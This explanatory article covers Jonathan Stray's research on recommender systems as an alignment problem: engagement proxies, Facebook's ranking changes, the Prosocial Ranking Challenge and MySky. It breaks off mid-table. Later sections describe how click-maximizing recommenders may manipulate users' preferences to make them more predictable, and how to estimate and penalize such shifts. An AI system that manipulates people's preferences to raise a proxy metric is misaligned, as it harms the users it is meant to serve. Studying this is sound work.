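# Jonathan Stray on recommender systems as a near-term AI alignment problem

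## How recommender systems work and how their objectives go wrong

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as posts, videos, news stories or products, for each user. Facebook's feed, YouTube's home page and Google News depend on one. Jonathan Stray, a computer scientist and former journalist at UC Berkeley, argues that these systems already have an AI alignment problem, because they optimize what a computer can count, such as clicks, instead of what people care about. Stray thinks the mismatch is worth fixing for its own sake, and that researchers may also learn something about aligning more capable AI by working on it.

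Stray first made this case as a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. In *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Stray (2020) warned that a social media product built to maximize user engagement might end up "figuring out how to addict us to clickbait and outrage". The post calls encoding the right goals in today's specialized systems "narrow alignment". In June 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley announced that Stray had joined as a visiting scholar to study how social media algorithms affect well-being. CHAI (2021) described the work as designing better recommenders for news and information. Stray is now a senior scientist there.

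### How a feed gets made

The earliest recommenders asked people what they liked. In the mid-1990s, a system called GroupLens collected one-keystroke ratings from readers of Usenet, an early internet discussion forum, and used the ratings of similar readers to predict what each person would rate highly. Netflix did much the same with star ratings. But few people will rate everything they read or watch, so designers turned to behavior they could record without asking, such as a click on a headline or a purchase. Stray (2021) told this history in *Beyond Engagement*, after a workshop on recommenders that the Partnership on AI held in September 2020. Recording behavior solved the shortage of ratings, but designers now had to infer from it what people valued.

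Companies keep the details of their current systems secret, but the general design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced it together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a matching account. Moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. Three stages follow:

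1. **Gathering candidates.** The system cuts a pool of perhaps millions of items down to 500 or so. Some platforms mostly take recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others run a small, fast model that imitates the main one.
2. **Scoring.** A larger model gives every candidate a number, meant to capture the value of showing that item to this user now, and the system sorts the candidates by it.
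3. **Adjusting the mix.** Scoring each item separately can fill the top of a feed with ten versions of the same outrage. So a last step spreads out topics and authors. Instagram's Explore page, for example, has penalized successive posts from the same account.

Most of the alignment problem sits in the second stage. Machine learning models, trained on past behavior, estimate the probability that this user will like the item, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

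score = w₁ · Pr(like) + w₂ · Pr(comment) + w₃ · Pr(share) + …

"Optimizing for engagement" means optimizing this weighted combination of predicted behaviors. The models only predict behavior, so even a perfectly accurate model would not determine how much a comment should count relative to a share. Engineers set these weights, which can be negative for behaviors that signal disapproval and can differ between users. The weights may also need revising when the interface changes, since a bigger "like" button attracts more careless likes. Real formulas also include terms unrelated to engagement, such as penalties for likely spam or low-quality news, so it is an exaggeration to say that any large platform optimizes for engagement alone.

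Predicted engagement is still the dominant ingredient in feed ranking because it keeps people coming back. The best public summary of the evidence is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which Stray co-wrote after a workshop with people from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. These comparisons overstate the effect of engagement prediction alone, because the standard feeds also used other ranking terms, but there is little doubt that it increases use.

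Advertising only partly explains why engagement dominates recommendation. Subscription services and charities also need people to use what they make, and a system that produces no engagement has no users. Stray notes that engagement dominates even at public-interest news organizations like the BBC. Changing the business model may therefore not solve the problem.

### When the measure and the goal come apart

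*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) defines value alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system's behavior fits the values of those on whose behalf it acts. For a recommender, that group includes users, the system's designers and society at large, whose wishes often conflict. None of them can give the system a complete list of what they value, so the designers supply a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of the outcome people care about. If the proxy differs from what the designers or users want, AI researchers call the problem reward misspecification. The system may then optimize the proxy flawlessly and still produce the wrong outcome.

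A gap between proxy and goal can be harmless until someone optimizes for the proxy. Stray uses a version of Goodhart's law in which turning a metric into a goal or an incentive changes what the metric means. This happens partly because publishers learn to write for clicks once clicks decide who gets an audience. But even if nobody tries to game the metric, a system that searches millions of items for the highest predicted click rate will tend to find the unusual ones whose click rate is far out of proportion to their worth.

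Clickbait is the standard example of a recommender's objective going wrong. Stray writes that it "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". Early news recommenders measured an article's value to the user by whether the user clicked on its headline. A click is evidence of interest, but users click before reading the article, so a click can't show whether the article delivered what the headline promised.

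Platforms noticed, and several began to measure time spent as well as clicks. A reader who leaves an article immediately was probably misled by the headline. Measuring time helps with clickbait, but Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time spent in an app could increase addiction, which is harder to measure than clickbait. Compulsive scrolling and enjoyment can look the same in the data. Christoph Trattner, who researches news recommenders, notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026) that a person may finish a video out of enjoyment or fear, or to check whether its claims are true, and that watch time alone is not a reliable way to distinguish these reasons.

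One response is for platforms to survey a small sample of users about particular posts. They can then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add that prediction to the score. Suppose, for example, that a system must choose between two items and scores each one as the chance of a click plus w times the chance that the user would call the item worth their time.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of "worth my time" | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 0.5 |
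|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Item B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Ranking by clicks alone picks A. The two items tie at w = 0.2, where 0.30 + 0.10w equals 0.20 + 0.60w, and B ranks first when w is higher. Neither the click data nor the survey data determines whether w should be above or below 0.2. Whoever sets w is making a value judgment about how much a person's considered opinion should count against their impulse, even if w looks like a tuning parameter.

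A platform could choose the w that brings the most users back next month. That is a reasonable business rule, but it still rests on a value judgment that return visits are what matter. It is also hard to apply, because Cunningham and colleagues report that estimating retention-maximizing weights takes either many large, long experiments or observational data with biases that nobody can credibly remove, and that the industry has no agreed method. Predictions of survey answers are rough as well, and one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2.

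### Why a partial proxy can backfire

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model to find out when a proxy that covers a good part of what people value isn't good enough.

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person can tell a machine about only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise forever. The machine then keeps increasing its proxy, which depends only on those J attributes, as far as the limits allow.

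The first result is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the proxy by reducing that attribute slightly to get a little more of one that the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

That outcome need not be a disaster, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The second result gives conditions under which the losses outweigh the gains and true utility eventually falls below any given level. One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under some technical assumptions, this holds, for instance, when the value a person gets from an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. The other is that something the proxy omits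 can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the recommender optimizes. If the recommender starts from a chronological or random feed with high diversity and well-being, utility rises for a while, flattens, and then drops below where it began. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

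To see how much the second condition matters, suppose that no attribute in the same example can go below zero. The best possible feed sets all four attributes to 5, for a total of 20. A machine that maximizes only the first two will push each to about 7.1 and leave the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. That is a serious loss for a feed that started near 20 but an improvement for one that started at 10. The theorem's unlimited loss requires an omitted attribute that can keep getting worse, and a machine that can keep using that decline to increase the attributes it counts. Whether diversity or community well-being behaves like that is an empirical question.

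The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Real platforms change theirs often, and Stray's 2020 post relied on this, observing that people supervise these systems and can change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell partly support this point by proving that a person can secure steady gains by repeatedly updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the updates. The model is therefore a good reason to distrust any metric left unchanged for long, but it does not show whether a particular feed has passed the point where more optimization hurts.

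### Measuring the gap

One can reasonably argue that the gap barely exists. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers can predict behavior poorly or reflect what respondents think they ought to want. On this view, someone who complains about angry political posts but reads them anyway has revealed a preference for them.

Platform insiders mostly doubt that engagement is a good measure of quality. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported large negative correlations between predicted engagement and measures of quality. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Some evidence points the other way. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed contained 70% more material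 from untrustworthy sources than the standard feed on Facebook, and 20% more on Instagram. But the standard feed's formula also included quality terms, so this is weak evidence about engagement ranking itself.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test on Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

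Overall, people liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the newest posts, by only 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Readers also judged those political tweets to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Compared with the chronological timeline, the algorithm's selection contained more hostility toward the other political side, and reading it made people feel somewhat worse about that side. Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement ranking increased time on the platform, so people's behavior and stated preferences differed, at least for politics.

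Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's survey answers. Anger and partisanship went down, but largely because tweets from the other side disappeared. The share of tweets attacking the other side hardly changed. So survey answers are also an imperfect proxy. The researchers note that twenty tweets is a small pool, and that users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool included some. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only one point in time.

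In a newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at people's values more broadly. They recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their own values on a standard psychological scale of 19 values, including caring, tradition and societal security. A language model fine-tuned on human ratings then identified which of these values each post expressed. This let the researchers compare what a person values, what the accounts they follow post, and which of those posts X promotes into its algorithmic "For You" feed.

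People's values correlated positively (0.30) with the posts of accounts they had chosen to follow, but negatively (−0.15) with what the algorithm amplified. The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was very slightly positive. These correlations are modest, and they are a less direct measure than Milli's question, because a person can rank tradition low and still be glad to read a post about it.

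Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation based on replies. The posts that people favorited or reposted matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, probably because people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted favorite. An algorithm with those weights would show people more of the kind of posts they argue with. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's news account, goes further, saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures for favorites and reposts do not support that general claim. Even the explanation based on replies rests on little data, 961 engagement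 events from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that it still needs a causal test.

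## Changing what recommenders optimize, and what happened when it was tried

Platforms usually change their ranking formulas in response to a particular complaint. Stray and colleagues reviewed changes at Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and other companies and found a common three-step procedure. First, somebody at the company notices a problem, such as clickbait, and names it. The company then finds a way for a computer to detect the problem, usually by having people label examples and training a classifier on the labels. Finally, engineers use the classifier to adjust the ranking. They can add its output to the training objective, favor product changes that reduce clickbait, or push individual posts down as the feed loads.

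The procedure often works. Classifiers trained on human labels have reduced clickbait more effectively than hand-built rules alone. Companies have also used the procedure to promote things they want more of. For instance, Spotify defined a playlist as "fair" if it included artists at different levels of popularity.

*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) uses executives' public accounts to reconstruct how YouTube moved away from a crude objective in stages. In 2011 an engineering leader, Cristos Goodrow, persuaded YouTube to optimize for watch time instead of views, and the company later set a target of a billion hours a day. But it also stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. This had reduced watch time by half a percent three weeks later, but Goodrow recalled that after three months watch time had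 recovered and then grown. From 2015 YouTube also surveyed viewers about their satisfaction and built the answers into its ranking objectives. Goodrow's recollection isn't strong evidence, but it is a reason to distrust short tests of how much watch time a better objective would lose.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a larger change and left a longer public record. In December 2017 two of its researchers summarized academic work on social media and well-being. They wrote that passively scrolling through other people's posts may make people feel worse, while exchanging messages and comments with friends can be good for them. A month later Zuckerberg changed the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions".

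To measure these interactions, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on or off the platform. In Stray's reconstruction, the company used the answers to train a model to predict whether a post would lead to a meaningful interaction for a given user. The News Feed formula then rewarded posts with high predictions, and each step in this process replaced well-being with something easier to measure.

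Stray found no record that Facebook had consulted users about the choice of metric, although some of them supplied the survey data. The company also published no results on well-being, so outsiders could not tell whether the plan had worked. It did tell investors that changes to video recommendations had reduced time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. People sometimes mistakenly attribute that drop to the related News Feed change.

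In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. Facebook had been giving one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment or message, with multipliers for how the people were connected. An angry argument could therefore earn as many points as a friendly conversation. Facebook's data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties complained that the new formula rewarded attacks, and one Polish party's team said the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

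These were internal analyses and politicians' own accounts, so they can't isolate the effect of the formula from everything else going on in politics. They also leave Stray's question about well-being unanswered. But they do show that the company had come to protect its proxy metric, even from a fix for the metric's side effects. In 2020 Facebook weakened part of the formula for posts about politics and health, but according to the documents, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the fix if it greatly reduced "meaningful social interactions".

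### Four alternatives

Stray and colleagues had already criticized the three-step procedure as reactive. Companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they are widespread, and each fix can take months or years of research, labeling and training. The procedure also depends on somebody at the company noticing a problem. This favors problems that affect the designers and their social circles, as well as the designers' moral views about what counts as a problem. Stray and colleagues proposed four ways to do better.

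One approach is to use better measures. Social scientists have spent decades refining survey questions about life satisfaction, and the engineering association IEEE has collected many of these questions in a standard for AI developers. The standard recommends comparing users of a system with non-users, before and after a change, which is roughly the evaluation that Facebook never published.

Another approach is to let the people affected take part in the design. In one project, drivers, donors, recipients and staff at a food-delivery charity each helped build models of how they would trade off, say, a driver's travel time against a neighborhood's poverty. For every donation, each model ranks the possible deliveries and gives more points to those it ranks higher, and the delivery with the most points wins. Participants saw the result as fairer, but Stray concedes that nobody knows how to do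 this with a billion users.

A recommender could also learn values interactively. Inverse reward design, a technique from AI alignment research, treats the objective a designer writes down only as evidence of what the designer wants. The system then accounts for a range of objectives that fit this evidence, which makes it less likely to optimize one flawed metric to an extreme.

The remaining proposal is to ask people for their judgment after they have had time to think. A platform could show users a summary of what it recommended over the past month and how they used it, then ask how well this matched their goals. That would give more weight to considered opinions than surveying users while they scroll.

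### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Researchers outside a company can test changes to its ranking formula by altering what a browser displays. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* to test five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. They mainly targeted affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other.

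Participants installed a Chrome extension. When someone opened a feed, the extension took the first posts the platform had selected, typically about 50, and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server reordered, replaced or added posts and sent the feed back. The control group's feeds also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that everyone had the same delay. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the researchers analyzed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the opening survey.

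The researchers chose two rankers themselves and picked three through a competition with academic judges. Both of their own used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped fund those two arms. The more successful one, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, sorted posts by

score = B − ½P − ½T

where B is a post's average rating for six qualities (reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity), P is its average for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T is its average for toxicity, insults, threats and identity attacks. The formula contains no likes or clicks, although the platform had already used engagement to select the posts. On average a post moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places out of 50.

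The table gives the effect of each ranker compared with the control group. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and use is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | User experience | Facebook use | Reddit use | X use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts by B alone | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
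| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Sorted posts by the full formula | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a Democrat rejecting reparations | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
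| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers measured it with an index that combined how comfortable people were having friends from each party and a "feeling thermometer" on which they rated each side from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.5. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the drop would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

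Reported user experience worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. The index was based on whether people said they had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Well-being, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not change. News knowledge did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

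### How solid the polarization result is

The effect on polarization is small and only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to almost zero. A table in the supplement shows that the 1.5-degree change on the thermometer is not significant at the 5% level on its own. Stray and colleagues write that participants grew warmer toward the other side and cooler toward their own, but neither change alone is statistically distinguishable from zero.

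The researchers had also registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and three of them changed: polarization, user experience and time on the platforms. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. A strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in user experience would meet that threshold, but the polarization result, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not. So the evidence that the rankers made people's experience worse is statistically stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

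That correction may be too harsh, since polarization was the main target and the researchers had committed in advance to pooling the five rankers. All five estimates also point in the same direction, though this adds less support than five independent comparisons would, because the researchers compared every ranker with the same control group. If that group happened to drift toward more polarization, every ranker would look good. The pooled result is also of limited use to a platform, because no platform would run an average of five rankers and the experiment wasn't large enough to establish which one works best.

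Only 53% of the participants analyzed completed either of the two later surveys, and 3,739 people completed the last, in January 2025. Dropout was similar in the treatment and control groups, so it is less likely to have biased the comparison between them. But people who keep a research extension on their computer for months may not be typical users. The sample also leaned left, with 62% identifying as Democrats or leaning that way. That lean probably matters less for the polarization result, since the effect was about the same for Democrats and everyone else.

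The supplement also reports that among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the reduction in polarization was only 0.015 standard deviations and not significant. When the researchers excluded only heavier users of X, the effect was back to 0.027. The benefit may therefore depend partly on X, but these comparisons are too imprecise to be sure.

### Did engagement suffer?

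The paper's subtitle is "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". In the main results, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.2 minutes on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%). The changes in minutes are small because people used these sites on their computers for only a few minutes a day. Facebook's loss is larger than the 5% fall that the company once thought worth reporting to investors. Total time on the three sites fell by about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level.

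The averages also have a problem. The paper presents them as covering all five rankers, but they are nearly identical, to the third decimal place, to the supplement's estimates for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. The likely reason is that the statistical model compares people who enrolled on the same day and are equally far from their start date on a given date. Most of the control group had start dates in September, like the Jigsaw-based rankers. The other three rankers started in October, so almost none of their users had a match in the control group, and they contributed almost nothing to the average. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise of only about 0.13 minutes on X, and falls of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

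The claim therefore holds for some rankers on X but not for most of them on Facebook. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker reduced polarization while people spent about 16% more time on X, so a platform's existing formula doesn't always maximize use. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team writes in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X differed from the other two platforms.

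Even the losses are small compared with what companies say they would lose by removing algorithmic ranking. While Australia was considering whether to make platforms offer chronological feeds, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that engagement falls by half with them (Constantin 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Mosseri has an obvious interest in the outcome, and time spent fell only 10% in Instagram's 2020 experiment. But either number is a reason to look for better ranking formulas before giving up on ranking.

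### Would a real platform see larger effects?

Stray and colleagues expect so, partly because the extension could not change feeds on phones. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, while the extension recorded an average of less than nine minutes on the three sites. Although people overestimate their own use, most of what participants saw was probably unaltered.

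The researchers also expect the effect to spread between users, because less polarized people tend to share less polarizing material. They expect politicians, journalists and other creators to adapt to a formula that rewards constructive posts. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues more generally that people learn from ranking what kinds of posts spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. The Polish party's turn to negative posts would be an example of this effect in a harmful direction.

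The effect could also weaken as creators learn to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate, much as publishers learned to write for clicks. The experiment could not detect this because only a few thousand people's browsers were using the formula, so no one had a reason to adapt to it.

Earlier experiments give mixed support. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that also used a browser extension, but only on X and for ten days. Moving hostile partisan posts down the feed warmed people's feelings toward the other party by about two degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with their own result of 1.5 degrees, but theirs is a change in the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Both experiments suggest that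 reducing hostile content helps.

In separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta switched people to chronological feeds, removed reshared posts, reduced content from like-minded sources and removed political advertising. They found no effect on polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks its results probably differed because of the content people saw. Showing people fewer posts from their own side, for example, does not make the posts they see from the other side more civil. That is plausible, but nobody has tested the two approaches side by side. The Meta studies could also have missed an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations.

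Single-session treatments, such as watching a video or talking with an opponent, reduce the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average, several times as much as the rankers did. But those effects tend to fade, and somebody has to deliver the treatment to each person, whereas a platform can apply a ranking change to everyone and leave it running. Stray and colleagues took their last measurements after three to four months of altered feeds. Users usually adjust in about that time, so novelty probably doesn't explain the result.

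### MySky and the choice of defaults

Stray has since helped build MySky, a feed that lets users choose its objective. It runs on Bluesky, a social network that allows outsiders to supply ranking algorithms. Stray and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, introduced MySky to a wider audience in September 2026, in DiResta and Kramer's *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. By then it had more than 60,000 daily users.

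MySky's settings follow the stages of an ordinary recommender. Users decide how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts that those accounts liked, topics they have liked before, and posts popular across the network. They then set one weight for predicted engagement and another for how "constructive" a post is. Other controls limit repeated authors and topics, and a panel shows why each post appeared. DiResta and Stray argue that "there is no value-free algorithm", so users should at least be able to see and change the values in theirs.

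In 2020 Stray argued that user control could not solve the problem alone, because most people would leave most settings untouched and because choices that suit each individual can still add up to a bad result for a community. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, also describe usability as a major barrier to adoption. Omar El Malki, who helped build another customizable Bluesky feed called Bonsai, says in Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* that not everyone is ready to put in the effort.

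If most people keep the defaults, the designers' values still matter most. MySky gives engagement and constructiveness equal weight unless the user changes them. In AT Protocol's developer post *MySky*, Stray supports using the constructive score by citing the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which he writes showed that bridging feeds "measurably reduce affective polarization". Bridging content here means posts with qualities such as curiosity, respect and reasoned argument. But the ranker that only promoted such posts had no significant effect. The version that worked also pushed hostile posts down, and even the two combined fell short of the 5% threshold. The experiment supports trying MySky's default, but it doesn't establish that the default will reduce polarization.

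## Preference change and manipulation

Letting people set a feed's objective, as MySky does, works best if they know what they want and using the feed doesn't change that. Platforms that learn from behavior also assume that people's choices are a guide to their wishes, and they usually ignore the possibility that the feed is shaping those wishes.

### What choices leave out

In *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani argue that watching people's choices cannot show what they want or what is best for them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons: people may be uninformed, coerced or addicted, they may have learned to expect little, or they may want something that nobody offers. A reader who would love good local reporting but never sees any may click on celebrity gossip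 instead, and the platform's data will then show a taste for gossip.

Even well-informed people with plenty of options choose things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move it out of reach, so a host who refills the bowl because it is empty could be making things worse.

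Their model splits each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2". With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but for each one the user still gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

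System 2 therefore gets an average of 1/(1 − q) items that it wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that it doesn't. If a wanted item is worth v on average, the net value of a visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| q | p | Average items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
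| 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | −4 |
| 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

As the content becomes more compulsive, visits get longer and less valuable. When p passes about 0.83, a visit does more harm than good, and a user who foresees this will stop opening the app. A platform tracking session length would see sessions lengthen steadily until the user suddenly left. It also couldn't distinguish the two kinds of nine-item visit in the table, although one is worth nine times as much as the other.

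The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model tries to make users happy but fails because it mistakes time spent for happiness. Engagement can still be a good guide for some content, but it is misleading when people keep consuming content after they would rather stop. The researchers suggest that platforms use small amounts of additional data to learn which kinds of content have this problem.

They also treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a moral assumption as well as a psychological one. Someone who feels they should be watching lectures may be wrong to regret an evening of comedy. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) go further in *Like It or Not*, arguing that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation. They criticize the usual justification, that recommenders make people better off by satisfying their preferences.

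Users can try to correct the system by ignoring what tempts them. Shirali (2025) calculates how hard this is in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for five. To make the rewarding video the better choice for an engagement-maximizing algorithm, the person must refuse the tempting one more than half the time. This is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. In the model, even a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes the algorithm much easier to steer.

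### When the feed changes what people want

In these models, people have conflicting preferences, but those preferences don't change. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI, wrote in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". An algorithm can more reliably find items that a predictable person will click. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and blamed such algorithms for helping to revive fascism.

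Much of this is theory. Software will tend to favor items that change people in ways that increase their clicks if it maximizes clicks over a long period, its selections can alter a person's later clicks, and its training can pick up that effect. It doesn't need to understand what it is doing. Whether real feeds meet these conditions and whether people with extreme views are easier to predict are empirical questions.

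A recommender's effect on preferences depends heavily on how far ahead it optimizes. A myopic ranker maximizes the chance of the next click, while a long-horizon ranker maximizes total clicks over many visits. Suppose a person visits 11 times and the system shows one item per visit. Item A averages 0.30 clicks each time it is shown. Item B averages only 0.25, but seeing it once changes the person so that later visits average 0.50 clicks each.

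| Strategy | Visit 1 | Visits 2 to 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show A every time | 0.30 | 10 × 0.30 = 3.00 | 3.30 |
| Show B once, then use the higher rate | 0.25 | 10 × 0.50 = 5.00 | 5.25 |

A myopic ranker shows A, because 0.30 is more than 0.25. Only the long-horizon ranker gains by choosing B for its effect on the user. A horizon of two visits is enough, because B is ahead by then, 0.75 to 0.60. The totals are the same whether B is the first lesson of a guitar course or an introduction to a conspiracy theory.

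In 2022 Stray and colleagues wrote that most deployed recommenders were myopic. Companies including YouTube and Meta had begun to use reinforcement learning, which trains software to maximize reward over a sequence of actions rather than only the next one. But a company that runs only myopic rankers still selects for long-term effects on users if it keeps whichever version brings the most people back the next month.

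### Estimating and penalizing preference shifts

Russell later helped develop a way to check for such effects before a platform releases a new recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a team that also included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, proposed the following steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose. Train a neural network to infer each person's preferences from this history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices and train the network to predict the choices that people actually made.
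2. Try out the new recommender on this model. The recommender offers a set of items, the model simulates a choice, and both go into the history for the next round. Many repetitions give a forecast of how preferences would change.
3. Compare the forecast with changes that the designers consider safe. The paper uses two baselines: the person's starting preferences, and the preferences they would develop if the items were random. The second is a rough stand-in for how people would change without a recommender.
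4. Train the recommender to stay close to those baselines as well as to produce engagement.

To measure closeness, the researchers ask how much the person would have valued the same items under the baseline preferences. If r(u) is the value of the chosen items to someone with preferences u, the distance from a safe baseline is the sum over time of

r(current preferences) − r(safe preferences)

A large distance means the person now enjoys things they would not otherwise have cared for. In the experiments, the penalized recommender maximized r(current) + r(starting) + r(random feed), weighted equally. The results below come from training and testing with full knowledge of how the users' preferences worked.

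| Recommender | Engagement | Value under starting preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
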